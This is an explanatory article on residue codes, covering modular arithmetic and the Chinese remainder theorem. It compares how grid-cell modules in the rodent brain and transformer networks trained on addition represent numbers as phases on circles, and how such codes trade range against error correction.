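# Modular residue codes in trained neural networks and in grid cells

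## Residues, phases and Fourier features

A residue code represents a number by its position on several repeating cycles at once. For example, a clock's hour hand shows where a moment falls in a twelve-hour cycle and the weekday shows where it falls in a seven-day cycle, but neither alone identifies the moment. Engineers use residue codes in computer arithmetic, and two other lines of research have found similar codes that nobody designed. *What Grid Cells Convey about Rat Location* (Fiete, Burak and Brookings, 2008) analyses grid cells, neurons in the rodent brain that fire at regularly spaced places, as a residue code for the animal's position. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) examines small neural networks trained on modular addition (addition that wraps round at a fixed number, as hours do at twelve) and finds that they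 add by rotating points on a circle. Large language models, which learn from ordinary text, also represent numbers partly as positions on circles. Whether the brain and these networks use the same solution is an open question.

### Arithmetic with remainders

The residue of a number is the remainder after division by another number, the modulus. Dividing 17 by 5 leaves 2, so 17 has residue 2 modulo 5, and so do 2, 7, 12 and 22. Since many numbers share a residue, one residue isn't enough to identify a number, but several together can identify it within a range. With the moduli 3, 5 and 7, the number 40 has the residues (1, 0, 5). No other number from 0 to 104 has that triple, and the next number that does is 145.

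The gap of 105 is the least common multiple of 3, 5 and 7, the smallest number that all three divide. As we count up from 0, each residue returns to 0 at the multiples of its own modulus, so all three are 0 together only at numbers that every modulus divides. The range of the code, which is the number of values it covers before a representation repeats, is therefore the least common multiple of the moduli. Fiete and colleagues illustrate this with the moduli 3 and 4, where the pair of residues goes through twelve combinations before returning to (0, 0).

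If the moduli are coprime, meaning they share no factor greater than 1, their least common multiple is their product, the largest it can be. The moduli 4 and 6 share the factor 2, so their residues repeat after 12 numbers instead of 24, and half of the 24 possible pairs never occur. The pair (0, 1), for instance, would need a number that is both divisible by 4 and odd.

For coprime moduli, the Chinese remainder theorem states that every combination of residues belongs to exactly one number below the product of the moduli. The name refers to the earliest known statement of the problem, in the *Sunzi Suanjing*, a Chinese manuscript of the third to fifth century. The proof also gives a recipe for recovering the number from its residues. *Residue Number System Comparison revisited, a software perspective* (Didier, Glandus and colleagues, 2026) gives the general form. For 3, 5 and 7, the recipe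 uses three helper numbers, each with residue 1 for one modulus and 0 for the other two: 70 for 3, 21 for 5 and 15 for 7. Multiplying each helper by the matching residue of (1, 0, 5) and adding the results gives 70 + 0 + 75 = 145, and subtracting 105, the product of the moduli, leaves 40.

A residue number system is a numeral system that writes numbers this way, as residues for several moduli that normally have no common factor. H. L. Garner described it in 1959, and according to Didier and colleagues its main uses are in signal processing and cryptography. The attraction is how it adds. Here is 40 + 23:

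| | modulo 3 | modulo 5 | modulo 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 23 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| plain sum | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| after wrapping round | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The result, (0, 3, 0), is the code for 63. Two of the three columns wrapped round, but neither passed a carry to its neighbours. In decimal addition, a carry may have to travel through every column before the answer is complete, as in 999 + 1. In a residue number system, all the columns can be added, subtracted or multiplied at the same time. *Computing with Residue Numbers in High-Dimensional Representation* (Kymn, Kleyko and colleagues, 2023) treats this carry-free arithmetic as the defining feature of such a system. The system's range is limited, however. Adding 40 and 80 gives (0, 0, 1), the code for 15, because 120 exceeds the range of 105 by 15, and this overflow can't be detected from the three residues.

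Residue codes make it hard to compare the sizes of numbers. Decimal digits are ranked, with the leftmost counting for most, but residues are not. The code for 40 is (1, 0, 5). Raising the first residue by one gives (2, 0, 5), which represents 5. Raising only the second gives 61, and raising only the third gives 55. Nearly identical codes can therefore represent numbers that are far apart, and looking at (1, 0, 5) and (1, 0, 6) does not show which number is larger.

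The usual way to compare two residue numbers is to convert both into a system whose digits have a rank. One such conversion rewrites 40 as 1 + 3 × 3 + 2 × 15, and for n moduli it takes n(n − 1)/2 multiplications per number. Didier and colleagues found a way to use one conversion instead of two if a spare modulus is available. Some extra information of this kind is needed because a negative difference otherwise looks just like a positive one. Suppose the spare modulus is 2, which records whether each number is odd or even. Subtracting 55 from 40 in residues gives the code for 90, since −15 wraps round to 105 − 15. But 90 is even, and an even number minus an odd one must be odd, so the subtraction went below zero and 40 is the smaller number.

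Kymn and colleagues point out that division has no general definition in the system, because dividing one whole number by another often does not give a whole number.

### Circles and rotations

The residues modulo 5 run 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and then return to 0. Spacing them evenly around a circle keeps 4 and 0 next to each other, whereas a straight line would put them at opposite ends. A residue's phase is its position on the circle expressed as an angle, so residue r modulo m has a phase of r/m of a full turn. The number 40 has a phase of 120° for modulus 3, 0° for modulus 5 and about 257° for modulus 7.

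Phases also work for quantities that are not whole numbers. If a cycle is 30 cm long, a point 100 cm along a track lies 10 cm into the fourth cycle. That is a third of the way round, so its phase is again 120°. For continuous quantities, and for circles inside neural networks, the cycle length is called the period instead of the modulus.

An angle jumps from 359° back to 0°, but the coordinates of the corresponding point on the circle change smoothly all the way round. For a number n and a period T, the horizontal coordinate is cos(2πn/T) and the vertical coordinate is sin(2πn/T), where 2π is a full turn in radians. Telling all the residues apart requires both coordinates. When T = 5, for example, residues 1 and 4 lie 72° above and 72° below the horizontal axis, so they have the same cosine and differ only in their sine.

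When a neural network processes a number, its internal values form a long list, which researchers treat as a point in activation space, a space with one dimension per value. A Fourier feature is a pair of directions in that space along which the point's coordinates follow the cosine and sine of the number at one period. (Fourier analysis splits a signal into waves of different periods.) As the number increases, these two coordinates trace a circle, completing one turn per period. The period need not be a whole number. With a period of 3.5, each step from one whole number to the next covers two sevenths of a turn, so the coordinates go around the circle twice in seven steps and stop at seven different places, one for each residue modulo 7. A single modulus can therefore appear in a network as several circles that visit the same residues in different orders, so there can be more circles than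 moduli.

Adding a number rotates the phase on each of these circles. Adding 1 moves the phase forward by 120° on the circle for 3, by 72° on the circle for 5 and by about 51° on the circle for 7. Adding 23 moves the phases by 2/3, 3/5 and 2/7 of a turn, ignoring whole turns. Starting from the phases of 40, this gives 0°, 216° and 0°, which correspond to the residues 0, 3 and 0 of 63. Wrapping round needed its own row in the table, but here it is part of the rotation, since a turn through 360° ends where it started.

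In terms of coordinates, a rotation from angle a by a further angle b follows two formulas from school trigonometry:

cos(a + b) = cos a · cos b − sin a · sin b

sin(a + b) = sin a · cos b + cos a · sin b

If b is fixed, cos b and sin b are constants, so the same linear operation on the code shifts the represented value by b from any starting point. This property is called translation symmetry. When a network has to add two inputs, a and b both vary. The formulas then require multiplying the coordinates of a by those of b, which a network that can only scale and sum its inputs cannot do. Kymn and colleagues build in this multiplication by hand. They write each phase as a complex number of length 1, so that multiplying two of these numbers adds their phases. A trained network has to learn its own nonlinear substitute for the multiplication.

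### Grid cells and transformers

Grid cells lie in the medial entorhinal cortex, part of the main cortical input to the hippocampus, which is important for spatial memory. Each cell fires whenever the animal comes near any corner of an imaginary triangular lattice spread over the floor (many papers call the pattern hexagonal because each corner has six neighbours). The cells are grouped into modules. All cells in a module share one spacing and one orientation and differ only in phase, meaning that their firing patterns are shifted relative to one another. An animal has a handful of modules, according to *If Grid Cells Are the Answer, What Is the Question?*, a review of theories of the grid code by Dorrell and Whittington (2026). Neighbouring modules differ in spacing by a factor of 1.2 to 2.0, according to *A geometric attractor mechanism for self-organization of entorhinal grid modules*,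 and the smallest spacing that Fiete and colleagues cite is about 30 cm. Because the lattice repeats in two directions, the phase within a module consists of two angles, and all possible pairs of angles together form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022), in *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, examined six modules in recordings from three rats. In all six, the joint activity lay on a torus while the rats foraged, and it moved smoothly across the torus as a rat moved about the arena. Five of the modules kept this structure in REM sleep and four in slow-wave sleep, when no movement through space could have imposed it.

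Most researchers think the main job of grid cells is path integration, which means keeping track of position by adding up one's movements. A step of 20 cm shifts the phase in each module by an amount that depends only on the step and on that module's lattice, so every module can update without input from the others. Fiete and colleagues identified this as carry-free addition and took it as a sign that the code suits path integration. They also found a corresponding weakness, which is that similar activity at two places is a guide to the distance between them only over short stretches. With periods of 17, 18 and 19 steps, for example, the phases (16, 16, 16) and (16, 17, 18) are similar but belong to positions 16 and 5,813.

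The networks are mostly transformers, the design behind today's large language models. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or numbers. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models studied in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025), has a single token for every whole number from 0 to 999. For each token the model looks up a learned list of values, the token embedding. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes everything after that in terms of the residual stream, a running sum at each token position that starts as the embedding and to which every layer adds its output. Attention layers move information between positions. Multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers work on each position separately and consist of many neurons. In the simplest version, each neuron takes a weighted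 sum of the values in the stream, passes it through a nonlinear function, and adds back a fixed list of values scaled by the result. At the end the model converts the stream into a score for each possible next token. Given "40 + 23 =", the circles for 40 and for 23 start out at different positions. Attention has to bring them together, and some nonlinear part of the network has to compute the products in the rotation formulas or something equivalent.

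### Periodic signal, readable residue, residue number system

Periodic activity in a brain or a network is fairly easy to find, but it does not by itself show that the system computes with residues. Concluding that it does conflates residues, phases and Fourier features.

A periodic signal is a quantity that varies with the represented value at a fixed period. For example, a city's electricity use has a period of seven days because it dips at weekends. But one day's figure does not identify the day of the week, because Tuesdays and Wednesdays look alike and a city can use more electricity on a freezing Sunday than on a mild Monday.

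A residue is readable if the activity for a single number is enough to tell which residue that number has, which is a stronger property than a periodic signal. In networks the usual test is a linear probe, a linear classifier trained on the activations to predict the residue. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) show in *Convergent Evolution* that a system can have the periodic signal without the readable residue. They trained several kinds of network on the same text and found periods of 2, 5 and 10 in the number embeddings of all of them. A linear probe recovered the residue modulo 10 quite well from the transformer's embeddings. The probe did no better than guessing on those of an LSTM, an older type of network that processes text one step at a time, even though the LSTM had a stronger signal at period 10. A successful probe shows only that the residue can be read from the activity. To find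 out whether the network uses it, researchers have to change the activity and see whether the network's answer changes.

A residue number system also requires several readable residues and arithmetic that operates on each residue separately. The least common multiple of the moduli must be larger than any one modulus, so that the residues together distinguish values that no single residue could. A single grid module does not meet this standard, however precisely it fires, because its activity is the same at any two points one lattice step apart.

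Having several residues is not sufficient either. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized language models represent numbers on circles with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100, along with a component that grows linearly with the number. Since 2, 5 and 10 all divide 100, the least common multiple is 100, and the three shorter circles add nothing to the range of the longest. They can only refine the rough value it gives, an arrangement known as a nested code. The residues may still all be perfectly readable, and the models may well add by rotating them. The linear component represents size directly, which a pure residue number system cannot do.

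Grid modules are a better candidate because one module's spacing is not generally a whole multiple of another's, so their combined phases can distinguish places over a range well beyond the largest spacing. That range depends on how finely the phases can be told apart, since spacings measured in centimetres may not have a least common multiple.

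## How large a range grid modules can represent

Even when the spacings of grid modules have a least common multiple, it is a poor guide to the range they can represent. Fiete and colleagues give the example of periods of 6.3, 11.9 and 15.4 cm, whose phases all return exactly to their starting values after 2,356.2 cm. But after only 108 cm, the phases are within 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 cm of those values. If neural noise blurs each phase by 1 cm, the two positions become indistinguishable, and the range shrinks from more than 23 m to about 1 m.

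Theorists have interpreted the grid code in two ways. In the first, the modules form a residue number system, and their combined phases identify places over distances far greater than the longest period. In the second, the code is nested, so the longest period is the whole range and the shorter periods only add precision. The cells may fire in the same way under both interpretations, which differ in how much space one set of phases has to cover.

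### Modules as a residue number system

Fiete and colleagues simplify the problem to an animal moving along a line. Their model doesn't specify how neurons generate or read the phases. Because modules with longer periods have proportionally wider firing fields, the model assumes that the uncertainty in each phase is a fixed fraction, δ, of the module's period. Fiete and colleagues set δ to 1/5, which they consider conservative. Two positions are distinguishable if at least one module's phase differs between them by more than δ. The range is the distance the animal can travel before every phase is back within δ of its starting value.

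A rough count shows why this range could be large. A module with δ = 1/5 has about five distinguishable phases, so N modules have 5^N combinations, and the animal moves on to a new combination about every fifth of a period. If it passed through every combination before any of them recurred, the range for periods of about λ would be

range ≈ λ × (1/δ)^(N − 1)

For twelve modules with periods of about half a metre, this gives an upper limit of roughly 24,000 km. No formula exists for the true value, so Fiete and colleagues searched for it numerically, moving outward from 0 until all the phases had returned to their starting values. With twelve periods from 30 to 74 cm in steps of 4 cm, the search ended at about 2 km. Much of the gap arises because a phase that is off by up to a fifth of a cycle in either direction still counts as the same, which leaves each module with about two and a half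 separate readings instead of five.

Two kilometres is still more than a rat needs, since rats forage over 100 m to 1 km. The position would be accurate to about 6 cm, a fifth of the shortest period. With 5,000 neurons per module, the code would need roughly 50,000 neurons. Fiete and colleagues compare this with place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that, in the idealized case, each fire in a single small area. Covering a square of 2 km by 2 km at the same resolution would need about ten billion place cells, but a rat's hippocampus has about a million neurons.

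In these calculations, the range grew exponentially with the number of modules. On the fitted curve, each extra module multiplies the range by about 2.7, so 24 modules would cover about 200,000 km. Adding the same number of neurons to existing modules would extend the range much less, because they would only make those modules' phases more precise.

The figure of 2 km therefore depends heavily on having twelve modules. With only the five shortest periods, 30 to 46 cm, the same search gives a range of about 4.1 m, which is nine times the longest of those periods but only the length of a room. Recordings have found four or five modules in a rat, although they have not covered the whole entorhinal cortex.

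The range also depends on the choice of periods. *Robust and efficient coding with grid cells* (Vágó and Ujfalussy, 2018) analyzes this dependence using the mathematics of approximating real numbers by fractions. Two modules whose periods have the ratio 3/2 realign after only three of the shorter periods. A ratio of 1.76 is close to 7/4, so the modules nearly realign after seven. The best ratio for two modules is the golden ratio, about 1.618, because fractions with small denominators approximate it badly. A slight departure from it can sharply reduce the range, so two modules would need implausibly precise tuning.

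More modules remove most of this sensitivity, since a place becomes ambiguous only where all of them coincide. Periods that work well in pairs can still work badly together. For example, in the set 1, 1.618 and 2.618, each period is the golden ratio times the one before, but all three nearly coincide at a distance of 8. For realistic levels of noise and numbers of modules, Vágó and Ujfalussy found that randomly chosen periods performed nearly as well as the best possible set. The spacings therefore don't have to be tuned during development to give a long residue range, as long as they avoid combinations that realign early.

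Fiete and colleagues argue for the residue interpretation partly on the grounds that modules can update without carries, and so without communicating with each other. They add that the modules can all work on similar scales. Six decimal digits can represent a million numbers, but the leftmost digit changes 100,000 times more slowly than the rightmost. Six residues with the moduli 13 to 18 can represent 1,113,840 numbers, and all change at similar rates. Every module could therefore have much the same circuit, with only modest differences in parameters.

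Grid modules can update without carries. This is a good argument that grid cells are path integrators, but it is weaker evidence for a long range, because modules in a nested code can update in parallel just as well. Decimal addition needs carries because each digit is rounded, so the tens digit doesn't change until the units overflow. A grid module's phase is continuous, so it shifts a little with every step and needs no carry.

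### Modules as a nested code

In *Resolution of Nested Neuronal Representations Can Be Exponential*, Mathis, Herz and Stemmler (2012) hold the range fixed and ask how precisely a given number of noisy neurons can represent a position within it. Their first module covers the whole range without repeating and gives an approximate position. The second module has a shorter period, so its error in centimetres is smaller, but each of its phases matches several positions, and the first estimate is used to choose among them. A third module then refines the second estimate in the same way.

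In a nested code, the error at each stage must be smaller than the next period. Mathis and colleagues set each period to the previous module's expected error multiplied by a safety factor. In simulations of a three-dimensional position with 512 cells per module, a safety factor of 20 improved precision as expected. With a factor of 1, adding finer modules did not improve it, because the coarse estimate was too uncertain to identify the correct cycle of the next module. When the periods shrink at a safe rate, each module improves precision by the same factor, so precision over a fixed range grows exponentially with the number of neurons. In the residue system, the range grows exponentially instead, at a fixed resolution.

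Wei, Prentice and Balasubramanian (2015), in *A principle of economy predicts the functional architecture of grid cells*, asked which periods would give a nested code the required resolution with the fewest neurons. In their simplest version, a reader of the code notes only the most active cell in each module. That places the animal somewhere inside one of the cell's firing fields, which have width l. Covering one period λ with such fields takes λ/l cells, or d times as many if d cells have to cover each point. For m modules, numbered from the longest period to the shortest, the total is

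N = d × (λ₁/l₁ + λ₂/l₂ + … + λₘ/lₘ)

Wider fields save cells, but there is a limit to how wide they can be. If a field in one module were wider than the next module's period, a cell in that next module could fire at two places inside the field, and the position would be ambiguous. The cheapest arrangement makes each field exactly as wide as the next period. Each term in the sum then equals the ratio r between one period and the next. (For the last module, r is the ratio of its period to its field width.) The resolution R, defined as the longest period divided by the narrowest field, is the product of the same ratios:

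R = r₁ × r₂ × … × rₘ

The task is now to minimise the sum of the ratios while keeping their product fixed, which requires making them all equal. With two modules and R = 16, for example, the ratios 4 and 4 add up to 8, while 2 and 8 add up to 10. The theory therefore predicts a constant ratio between neighbouring periods, so that the spacings form a geometric series.

To find the best value of the ratio, note that reaching the resolution R with equal ratios takes ln R / ln r modules, which gives

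N = d × ln R × r / ln r

A larger ratio means fewer modules with more cells in each. The value of r / ln r is 2.89 at r = 2, 2.73 at r = 3 and 2.89 at r = 4, with a minimum at r = e, about 2.72. On a surface the fields have to cover an area, so r² replaces r in the formula and the optimum is r² = e, or r ≈ 1.65. In two dimensions, avoiding ambiguity with the fewest cells is also the same problem as packing discs as densely as possible, and the solution is the triangular lattice that grid cells have.

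For a more sophisticated reader, which weighs the activity of all the cells, Wei and colleagues found that the best ratio on a surface is about 1.44. This is smaller than the simple reader's ratio because each fine module has several peaks of probability, and the coarser modules must already have made the positions of the neighbouring peaks unlikely. With both readers, the number of neurons rises slowly around the optimum, staying within 5% of the minimum for ratios from 1.43 to 1.96 with the simple reader and from 1.28 to 1.66 with the sophisticated one.

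The derivation assumes that the range equals the longest period, and Wei and colleagues defend this partly on anatomical grounds. Each level of the medial entorhinal cortex, from top to bottom, projects mainly to the corresponding level of the hippocampus, so a place cell receives input from perhaps a quarter of the grid system. Such a cell would not get the phases of many modules together, which a residue code needs. In a nested code, partial input would still give a position. However, cells at the top of the hippocampus receive little input from the largest modules, so they should have several firing fields in a large space. Early recordings did find several fields, but they were scattered irregularly, whereas simple sums of grid inputs would produce an orderly pattern. This finding is hard to count for or against the theory, because other evidence indicates that place cells don't arise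 from grid inputs alone.

### One set of periods read both ways

*Using Grid Cells for Navigation* (Bush, Barry and colleagues, 2015) uses modules with periods of 50, 30 and 20 cm to illustrate long-distance navigation. The ratios between these periods, 1.67 and 1.5, would suit a nested code. If the phases are exact, the modules have a range of 50 cm as a nested code and 300 cm as a residue code, because all three phases repeat together only after 300 cm.

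Suppose the animal is 10 cm from the start of a track, so that each module's phase corresponds to 10 cm. Noise then shifts the phase of the 50 cm module by a fifth of a cycle, to 20 cm. In the nested code, the longest module gives a first estimate of 20 cm. The 30 cm module fits 10 or 40 cm, and 10 is closer. The 20 cm module fits 10, 30 or 50 cm, and 10 is again closest, so the final estimate is correct despite the noise. In the residue code, the phases 20, 10 and 10 exactly match a different place, 70 cm from the start, so the estimate is wrong by 60 cm.

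The nested code also fails when the error in the longest module exceeds 15 cm, half the next period. The reader then picks the wrong cycle of the 30 cm module, and the final estimate is off by 20 cm or more. Smaller errors in the longest module don't affect the final estimate, and small errors in the shortest module shift it only slightly.

By Fiete and colleagues' measure, the residue range of these modules depends sharply on δ, the smallest difference at which two phases can be told apart. The range is 298 cm if δ is a tenth of a cycle, but only 56 cm, barely more than the longest period, if δ is a fifth of a cycle. It drops because all three phases return to within 0.15 of a cycle of their starting values at about 57 cm.

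The two readings differ here only in which positions they allow. A residue decoder restricted to the first 50 cm could have ruled out 70 cm, which is how unused range can be used to correct errors.

### What the measured spacings show

Early studies sampled too few cells per animal to show whether grid spacing changes smoothly or in jumps. Stensola, Stensola and colleagues (2012), in *The entorhinal grid map is discretized*, recorded 968 grid cells in 15 rats, with up to 186 cells in one animal, while the rats foraged in boxes 1 to 2.2 m wide. In every rat the spacings clustered around a few values, and lattice orientation changed at the boundaries between clusters. No animal had more than four or five detectable modules. The electrodes spanned at most about half of the entorhinal cortex from top to bottom, so Stensola and colleagues extrapolated to a total number of modules in the upper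 single digits.

They also tested whether the modules act independently, by moving a wall to shorten a familiar box from 150 to 100 cm in four rats. Cells in the module with the smallest spacing kept nearly the same pattern, while the patterns of the modules with larger spacing shrank along with the box. Both theories need modules that can operate separately, but this degree of independence is a problem for a residue code. If some modules rescale and others don't, the combination of phases at a given place changes and may match that of a place metres away.

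The ratios between neighbouring spacings averaged 1.42 overall, and 1.40, 1.43 and 1.43 for the three successive steps. An older data set that Wei and colleagues reanalysed has an average of 1.64 across six ratios. Reported averages run from about 1.4 to 1.7, close to the two predictions of 1.44 and 1.65.

That agreement is only weak support for the theory, because the theory allows so much variation. The ratios in individual animals run from 1.2 to 2.0, and under the theory, depending on how the brain reads the code, ratios anywhere from 1.28 to 1.96 can be nearly as efficient as the best one. Wei and colleagues instead regard the variation as a successful prediction, since selection would only weakly favor an exact value when the optimum is shallow. The ratio of grid spacing to field width is stronger evidence for the nested code. The simple reader also predicts 1.65 for this ratio, and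 the measured value was 1.63 in normal mice and 1.66 in mutant mice with larger grid spacings.

It is also doubtful that the spacings form a geometric series. Stensola and colleagues inferred one from averages across rats, but they report that the ratios differed from animal to animal. The average ratio can be constant even if no single animal has a constant ratio. A true geometric series would not rule out a residue code either, since Vágó and Ujfalussy show that three periods with a constant ratio of about 1.26 avoid early coincidences well.

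### Modules with whole-number ratios

Khona, Chandra and Fiete (2025), in *Global modules robustly emerge from local interactions and smooth gradients*, explain the spacings by how the cortex might develop, without reference to any code. They model the cortex as a sheet of neurons that mostly inhibit their neighbours. This inhibition makes activity settle into evenly spaced bumps, which are farther apart where the inhibition reaches farther. Several properties of entorhinal neurons change gradually from the top of the region to the bottom, so Khona and colleagues increased the reach of the inhibition gradually too. The spacing then changed smoothly, and no modules appeared.

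Modules appeared when Khona and colleagues added a second, slightly wider interaction with the same reach everywhere. This interaction favours a fixed set of spacings, which in the simplest case are one length divided by successive whole numbers. The graded interaction, whose preferred spacing changes gradually along the sheet, selects among them, so the activity stays at one favoured spacing for a stretch and then jumps to the next. Khona and colleagues call this peak selection. It predicts that the ratio between neighbouring spacings falls from one step to the next, as in 3/2, 4/3 and 5/4, instead of staying constant.

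One of the rats recorded by Stensola and colleagues had four clear modules, whose spacings fit this prediction closely. The table compares these spacings with 195 cm divided by 2, 3, 4 and 5, and with a geometric series that has the same first and last values.

| | Module 1 | Module 2 | Module 3 | Module 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured spacing (cm) | 98.4 | 65.0 | 48.4 | 38.8 |
| 195 cm divided by 2, 3, 4, 5 | 97.5 | 65.0 | 48.8 | 39.0 |
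| Constant ratio of 1.364 | 98.4 | 72.2 | 52.9 | 38.8 |

The whole-number series is off by at most 1 cm, compared with up to 7 cm for the geometric series. Khona and colleagues also report good matches in other animals with several measured periods. The averages across all of Stensola and colleagues' rats fit less well. If every rat had these four modules, the average ratio should rise from 1.25 for the smallest pair to 1.5 for the largest, but it is about 1.4 at every step. The electrodes may have reached different modules in different rats, which would blur such a trend. To settle this, researchers would need to record complete sets of modules from many individual animals.

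If Khona and colleagues are right, development would produce an average ratio near 1.4 anyway, so that average is not evidence that evolution minimized the number of neurons. *A geometric attractor mechanism for self-organization of entorhinal grid modules* presents another developmental model, which yields a constant ratio, so the two mechanisms make different predictions about individual animals.

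Whole-number ratios would also be bad for a residue code. Periods of 97.5, 65, 48.75 and 39 cm all realign at 195 cm, only twice the longest period. With the measured spacings, all four phases return to within roughly 2% of a cycle of their starting values at about 195 cm. Along a line on which the lattices are aligned, this rat's residue range would therefore be less than 2 m. Even if the phases were five times as precise as Fiete and colleagues assumed, the range would hardly increase. A code built for a long range should have non-harmonic ratios, meaning ratios that are not close to simple fractions.

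One factor that could extend the range is the shape of the fixed interaction in Khona and colleagues' model, which can shift the whole numbers by a constant. If the shift is a quarter, the periods are the length divided by 2.25, 3.25, 4.25 and 5.25, and they realign exactly only after four times that length. The ratios between successive periods barely change, with the first falling from 1.5 to 1.44, so estimating the residue range requires very precise measurements of the spacings.

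The other is orientation. Stensola and colleagues found that modules with different spacings often have different orientations. Rotating a lattice by 5° moves a point 195 cm from the center of rotation by 17 cm, which is almost half of this rat's smallest spacing. Lattices that would realign if they were parallel can therefore fail to realign on a surface. Fiete and colleagues calculated the range only along a line, and Vágó and Ujfalussy extended their results to two dimensions for lattices with aligned axes, so neither gives the range of a real rat's rotated modules.

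### Larger spaces and three dimensions

Recordings in boxes 2 m wide can't show which reading is right, because only one or two periods of the largest modules fit inside them. The longest period is also uncertain. Bush and colleagues put the largest recorded spacing at more than 3 m and suggest it belongs to the fourth or fifth of up to ten modules. Wei and colleagues cite periods of at least 10 m on an 18 m track. If the smallest of ten modules had a period of 39 cm and each period were 1.42 times the one before, the largest would be about 9 m.

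A nested code of that size would cover a large room but not a foraging range of hundreds of metres. Wei and colleagues reply that rats typically find their way home over a few tens of metres, and that grid cells might divide a large environment into sections, each with its own map. There is some evidence of such divisions. *Slow synaptic plasticity from the hippocampus underlies gradual mapping and fragmentation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2025) attributes the fragmentation of grid maps in novel spaces to slow changes in synapses. A nested code still works after a break in the map if something else identifies the section, but a residue code has to start again because phases on the two sides of the break no longer measure distance from the same origin.

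The most useful recordings would follow several modules at once in a familiar space many times longer than the longest grid period. In a residue code, each module's lattice must continue without breaks, and the modules' combined phases must distinguish places that no single module can. The lattices would also have to be very regular, because if two cells in a module differ in spacing by 1%, their firing patterns drift apart by a whole cycle after a hundred periods. Redman reports in *Robust variability of grid cell properties within individual grid modules enhances encoding* that properties do vary within modules and that this variation helps to encode local space. Such variation would complicate the idea that each module has one exact period.

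Even unbroken lattices would show only that the information is available. The pattern of a rat's errors could show whether the brain uses it. If it does, a rat navigating without landmarks should sometimes confuse places that are far apart but have similar phases. Silencing modules could also test this. Fiete and colleagues predict that losing more modules than the code can spare should harm navigation equally at short and long distances. In a nested code, losing the smallest module should mainly reduce precision, while losing a larger one should cause large errors.

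Extended to three dimensions, the theory of Wei and colleagues predicts that firing fields form a lattice with the same arrangement as one of the densest ways of stacking spheres, and a spacing ratio of about 1.40 for the simple reader. Recordings from flying bats and from rats climbing through a three-dimensional frame have not shown such a lattice. The bats' firing fields tend to keep a typical distance from their neighbours, but they don't repeat regularly throughout the space. Without a repeating lattice there is no fixed period, so neither way of calculating the range applies to these cells when an animal moves through a volume.

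## How a code made of several phases corrects errors

A residue code can have a much longer range than an animal or a calculation needs. Any combination of residues or phases that falls in the unused part of the range must contain an error, and the nearest permitted combination is a good guess at the original. Engineers use the term "redundancy" for capacity left unused so that errors can be detected and corrected.

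### Spare residues

The moduli 3, 5, 7 and 11 can represent 1,155 numbers. Suppose we use them only for 0 to 14, which the moduli 3 and 5 could represent on their own. The number 11 has the code (2, 1, 4, 0). If an error changes the residue modulo 7 from 4 to 5, the result is (2, 1, 5, 0), which is the code for 341. Since 341 is above 14, at least one residue must be wrong. We can find out which by leaving out each residue in turn and decoding the other three.

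| Modulus left out | Remaining residues | Smallest number that fits | Between 0 and 14? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1, 5, 0 | 341 | no |
| 5 | 2, 5, 0 | 110 | no |
| 7 | 2, 1, 0 | 11 | yes |
| 11 | 2, 1, 5 | 26 | no |

Only one choice gives an allowed number, and that number is 11.

This works because two different numbers from 0 to 14 can share at most one of the four residues. If they shared two, their difference would be a multiple of both moduli and therefore at least 3 × 5 = 15. So the codes of any two allowed numbers differ in at least three residues. After a single error, the code is one change away from the original and at least two changes away from every other allowed code.

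Suppose a code uses N coprime moduli and allows only numbers below the product of the K smallest. Any two allowed codes then differ in at least N − K + 1 residues, so the code can detect up to N − K wrong residues and correct up to (N − K)/2, rounded down. With N = 4 and K = 2, it can detect two errors but correct only one. For example, two errors can turn the code for 11 into (1, 1, 1, 0). This is one change away from (1, 1, 1, 1), the code for 1, so the decoder would return 1 instead of 11.

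A longer range makes the code less able to correct errors. If we allow all the numbers from 0 to 104, then K = 3, and the code can detect one error but can't correct it. For example, a single error could turn either 11 or 26 into (2, 1, 5, 0).

Because residues are added without carries, an error also stays in its own residue during addition. Adding 3 to the faulty code (2, 1, 5, 0) gives (2, 4, 1, 3), which differs from the code for 14 only in the residue modulo 7. The error can therefore be corrected after the addition.

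Trying every possible set of faulty residues takes too long in a large code. Fiete, Schwab and Tran (2014), in *A binary Hopfield network with 1/log(n) information rate*, instead use a known algorithm that looks for a suitable multiplier. In the example the multiplier is 7. Multiplying 341 by 7 gives 2,387, subtracting 1,155 twice leaves 77, and 77/7 = 11. The multiplication removes the error because any multiple of 7 has residue 0 modulo 7. They show that a network of simple threshold neurons could run this algorithm. They also replace each neuron with a cluster that decides by majority, so that the decoder tolerates noise in its own neurons. Several steps have to run one after another, which makes the network slower than its modest size suggests.

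### Small errors in every phase

In the worked example, three residues were exactly right and one was wrong. Noise in grid cells instead shifts the phase of every module a little, so there is no single faulty module to leave out. Sreenivasan and Fiete (2011) analyse this case geometrically in the *Supporting Information* to their paper on grid cells as an error-correcting code.

The phases of N modules can serve as the coordinates of a point in an N-dimensional cube whose sides are one cycle long. When a phase completes its cycle, the point leaves through one face of the cube and re-enters through the opposite face, which makes the cube a torus. As an animal walks along a track, all the phases advance steadily and the point traces a line that winds around the torus. Inside the cube, this line forms many parallel strands. Each point on a strand represents a position on the track, and the space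 between strands contains combinations of phases that match no position exactly.

Noise pushes the point off its strand in a random direction, and the decoder moves it to the nearest point on any strand. If the noise is smaller than half the gap between neighbouring strands, the point returns to the correct strand and the sideways part of the error disappears. The part along the strand remains, because the decoder cannot distinguish it from a small step by the animal. If the noise is larger than half the gap, the decoder may move the point to a neighbouring strand, which can represent a place many metres away.

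For the rat whose four spacings are close to 97.5, 65, 48.75 and 39 cm, the closest strands on a 150 cm track represent places 83 or 112 cm apart, and the gap between them is 0.45 of a cycle. A decoder can therefore always correct errors of up to 0.11 of a cycle in every module at once, which is about 4 cm in the smallest module and 11 cm in the largest. All four phases realign after 195 cm, so on a track longer than that the gap would be zero.

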